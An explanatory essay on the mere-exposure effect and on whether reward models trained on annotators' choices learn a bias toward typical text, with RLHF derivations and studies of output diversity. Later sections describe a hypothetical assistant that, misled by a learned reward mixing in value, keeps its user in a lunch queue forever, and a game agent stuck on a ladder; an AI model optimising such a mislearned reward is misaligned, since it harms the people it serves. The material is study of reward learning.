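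A 1989 meta-analysis of two decades of experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. This is a moderate effect, with exposure accounting for about 7% of the variation in liking. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking for images rises with exposure at first, then levels off and falls. It did not find this pattern for sounds, but Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found a similar rise and fall when people listened closely to realistic pieces of music. When people heard the music only in the background, their liking for a piece increased the more often they heard it.

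*Headlines win elections*, a study of how fictitious news affects voting, reports that about ten exposures usually produce a reliable effect, while 30 or more can reverse it for some kinds of material. The settled diner has eaten at A thousands of times. If repeated lunches worked like repeated brief images, familiarity would have stopped adding to her enjoyment long ago, but the two are very different.

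The effect also depends on what people are exposed to. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not, even though people found all the odours more familiar.

Psychologists disagree about why the mere-exposure effect occurs. Zajonc thought that people are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad happens. Others think that familiar things are easier for the brain to process, and that people either enjoy this ease or mistake it for liking. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that people come to like repeated things because they stand out from their surroundings. In one of their experiments, people saw some images nine times and liked them more when the other images appeared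 less often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. This makes it harder to interpret the mere-exposure effect as a love of predictability, because an image shown nine times should be equally familiar however often the others appear.

Mrkva and Van Boven also cite the 1989 meta-analysis, which found a significant effect only when different images appeared in the same series, where some could stand out. The 2017 meta-analysis supports them less, since it found that liking rose and then fell with both mixed and unmixed series.

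The effect doesn't always appear. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022), in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, hoped to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents before they moved. They first ran four online experiments, each with 92 to 96 people, who saw neutral faces up to seven times. Repetition did not increase liking in any experiment, and the data in each were at least 16 times more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one. The participants did prefer younger faces, so their ratings could reveal a preference. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to rate some strangers as more likeable than others, and most participants had noticed the repetition.

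People therefore probably have some taste for the familiar, but it is modest and depends heavily on the material. That is not enough for an observer to attribute most of a person's routine to this taste.

### What infants look at

Infants can't rate pictures, so psychologists measure how long infants look at them. In a common experiment, an infant looks at one image until bored, and then sees that image and a new one. If the infant looks longer at one of them, it can tell them apart, but this doesn't show which one it likes. It may look longer at a familiar face because the face is comforting, or at a strange face because the face is worrying.

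Clark describes experiments by Kidd and colleagues (2012) that varied predictability more finely. They showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of events and calculated the negative log probability of each event, the same quantity as surprise in the free-energy principle. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. Kidd and colleagues called this a "Goldilocks effect" and suggested that infants avoid wasting attention on events that are too simple or too complex.

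This result counts against the idea that infants simply seek either predictability or surprise, at least in what they look at. But an infant who values only learning would look at moderately surprising events whether or not it enjoyed them. To find out what it liked, researchers would need other evidence, such as how hard it would work to bring an event back.

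## Do reward models trained on human choices pick up a taste for the familiar?

Chatbot developers infer rewards from human choices on a very large scale. They begin with a *language model*, a program that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text and writes by choosing likely words one after another. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person called an *annotator* picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a *reward model*, a second program that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, assuming that

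$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\right)}.$$

This is the softmax formula for two options with $\lambda = 1$, so the developers are treating annotators as soft-optimal agents. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If annotators favour answers that sound familiar, the scores will partly reward familiarity, and training will push the language model towards familiar-sounding answers.

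### Do annotators prefer typical answers?

Language models tend to lose variety during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a model that gave the same joke about a flat tyre all five times they asked for a joke about cars. Earlier explanations mostly blamed the training algorithm, but Zhang and colleagues also blame the annotators. People tend to like familiar things and easy reading, so annotators may favour *typical* text. Zhang and colleagues call an answer typical if the original language model, before any training on human choices, gives it a high probability. They write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that model's probabilities and suppose that

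$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \epsilon(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term resembles the action-familiarity reward $\lambda \log \pi$, but it rewards what people commonly write rather than what the agent commonly does.

To estimate $\alpha$, they needed answers of similar quality, so they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one language model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard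 deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, from about 41% to 59%.

The estimate of $\alpha$ may include a preference for clarity, because a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is just as correct. In four other collections, the more typical answer won 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. That evidence is weaker because those comparisons did not hold correctness constant, and in one collection GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

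### How training magnifies the bias

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from the original. The training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the KL divergence and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)},$$

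where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is zero when two policies match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Substituting the biased reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

The noise drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

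Suppose a chatbot suggests places for lunch, and for a particular customer cafés A and B are equally good. The original model suggests A 60% of the time and B 40%. If annotators had no bias, training would leave these figures alone. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 5, the exponent is 6, and A's share rises to

$$\frac{0.6^6}{0.6^6 + 0.4^6} \approx 92\%,$$

which leaves B with 8%. A second round of training with the same reward, and the penalty now measured from the trained model, would raise the exponent to 11 and A's share to almost 99%. Just to keep its original 40%, B would have to be the better suggestion by $\alpha \log 1.5$, or about $0.41\alpha$.

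The ratio of 5 is only an illustration. The estimates of $\alpha$ can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the *average* log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer has 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would be 1.03, and A's share would rise from 60% to 60.3%. For ten-token answers, the exponent would be 1.57 and A's share about 65%. In both cases the model would be far from telling the same joke every time, though an exponent only slightly above 1 can matter for long answers, whose probabilities may differ by many powers of ten.

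### Other causes of sameness

Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that annotators' choices explain only part of the loss of variety. They scored the variety of poems from one family of models at each stage of training. The score fell from 45% to 21% when the model learned to imitate example answers, and then to 11% when it learned from pairwise choices. Most of the loss therefore came before the developers used any choices. In the Olmo 3 family of models, the effect of the same training method on variety also depended on the training data, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

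It is also unclear whether models converge on what is typical. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88% of 20,000 stories written by four models contained at least one of 11 words that are uncommon in published English fiction, and more than half featured a lighthouse. Only about 4% of the stories in one model's later training data contained any of the 11 words. A bias towards common text would not obviously lead to lighthouses, unless the original model already favoured them when asked for a short story. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are instead more varied than the text they are meant to match.

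*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its proposed remedy, which is to ask a model for several answers along with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method worked about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse. Even a successful remedy would not show that annotators had caused the problem.

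Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the correlation between five reward models' scores for answers and how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. The correlations could be positive or negative. Their size averaged about 0.1, but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, so these reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. The test can't detect a bias towards text that is probable under every language model, because comparing each model with the panel cancels out what they share.

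### A preference, an easy read or a sign of quality?

If annotators do favour typical text, whether developers should correct for it depends on the reason.

Annotators may enjoy familiar writing, in which case a chatbot that produces it is giving people what they like. But choosing the more conventional of two jokes doesn't show that someone wants to hear it every day. If a reward model scores one answer at a time, its score can't reflect whether the last five answers were the same.

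Annotators may instead mistake ease of reading for quality. In that case, $\alpha$ belongs to their planner, not their reward, and developers should try to remove it. Developers could give annotators more time or ask them to explain their choices, then see whether $\alpha$ shrinks.

Typical text may also be better on average. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make a model write stories that were less predictable but just as good. Asking it for an improbable story did not work. Making its word choice more random lowered predictability in 19 of 20 pairs, but some of the stories stopped making sense. For example, the characters and narrator of one story disagreed about whether a river was on a map.

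The two researchers then rated eight pairs of stories without knowing how the model had produced each one. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. The sample was small, and they had chosen four of the pairs for their extreme differences in predictability. Still, an annotator who chose the more typical story in pairs like these would often have had a good reason.

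Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training gives language models themselves a preference for predictable writing. They followed two families of models through several stages, including training on pairwise choices. The trained models' stories were less surprising per token, as measured by an outside model, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% to 25% in the other. But when the researchers asked the models which of two stories was better, training raised their estimated preference for the predictable one by less than a percentage point. The data could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. These models were not reward models, so the result is only indirect evidence about what reward models learn from annotators.

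Enjoyment, ease of reading and a sensible judgement of quality could each produce the same choices in HelpSteer. Developers could not work out which was responsible by fitting the reward model more accurately.

### When a means looks like an end

An annotator who can't check whether an answer is correct may pick the conventional one as a means to that end, because conventional answers are usually right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly reward learning can go wrong when it confuses means with ends. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she did so for her health, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that infers she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often.

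A reward model trained on human choices can learn value instead of reward. A common way to learn rewards is to show people two short clips of behaviour and assume they choose by the total reward within each clip. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, the learned reward can be the value function plus a constant. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, single-step clips from the same starting state, and enough comparisons to connect all the states.

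The diner might prefer a clip that ends at café A's door to one that ends at B's, because A's meals are good more often. The learned reward could then give her 0.2 just for arriving at A. A program that adds this bonus to the reward for food counts A's reliability twice. If café D opens, with a 0.8 chance of a good meal but no bonus, the program will score A at 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. It will keep sending her to A as if she were attached to it, although she chose it because it was reliable.

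This mistake loses her only a tenth of a good meal per lunch. Marklund and colleagues' main example, which has three states, shows how she could lose far more. In café terms, suppose the diner gets a reward of 0 for each minute at the office, −1 for each minute in the queue at her usual café, and 100 for a minute at the table. Each minute at the office, she has a 0.01 chance of getting away to the queue. A minute in the queue gets her to the table, and a minute later she is back at work. If she always moves on when she can, her reward averages 0.97 a minute.

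Suppose an assistant plans her day using a mixture of her rewards and the values of the states. The queue's value is almost as high as the table's, because lunch comes next. If value makes up just over 2% of the mixture, the assistant will keep her in the queue for ever. She then gets −1 a minute, the worst possible average.

Under potential shaping, a later penalty would cancel the bonus for standing in the queue, but here the assistant can collect the bonus every minute. The damage can be this large only if the most rewarding states are hard to return to and some state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in.

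Marklund and colleagues' theorem about small amounts of confusion covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that learned rewards in practice are exact mixtures of reward and value. But they point to similar behaviour in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play video games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it went to the top rung and stayed there.

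### What was a language model trained to do?

An outsider may want to know what a chatbot's training rewarded, and can apply IRL to the chatbot itself. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, there are no later states to consider, so reward and value can't be confused. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

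If training reached the best policy, someone who knew $\beta$ and both models' probabilities could therefore calculate the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Lunch suggestions A and B went from 60% and 40% to 92% and 8%, so A's reward is about $2\beta$ higher than B's. The calculation doesn't show whether annotators thought A was better or just more typical, because it recovers only the sum of $q$ and $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

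Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to recover a reward from samples of text instead. They trained small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they knew the right answer in advance. Their method then had three steps:

1. For each model, collect 20,000 pairs of completions, one from before the training and one from after it.
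2. Fit a reward that gives the later completion in each pair a higher score.
3. Give extra weight to *failures*, which are pairs that the current estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and repeat.

They tested two ways of finding failures, one using known toxicity labels and one using only the estimated reward. The table gives results for their 410-million-parameter model. Separation measures how well the recovered reward distinguishes the two kinds of text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance compares the recovered reward with the true one after removing differences in scale and any added constant. The distance runs from 0 for identical rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

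| Method | Separation | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.89 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.90–0.91 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Failures found from the estimate alone | 0.90–0.92 | 0.82–0.85 |

One of the two versions without labels gave the best separation, but both ended up further from the true reward than standard IRL. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest, which contradicts their own figures. They also prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer candidate rewards. However, the researchers choose those requirements, and a smaller set isn't necessarily closer to the true reward.

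To test the recovered rewards, Patel and colleagues used them to train an original model again. About 6% of its output was then toxic, compared with 9% using standard IRL and 4% using the true reward. The recovered reward therefore helped reduce toxicity, but they caution that it may miss the models' broader preferences, because they chose the prompts to provoke toxic text. If the training had also made the completions more conventional, a reward for conventional text would have helped to distinguish the two completions in each pair. That could have moved the recovered reward further from the true one, but the distance alone would not have shown why.
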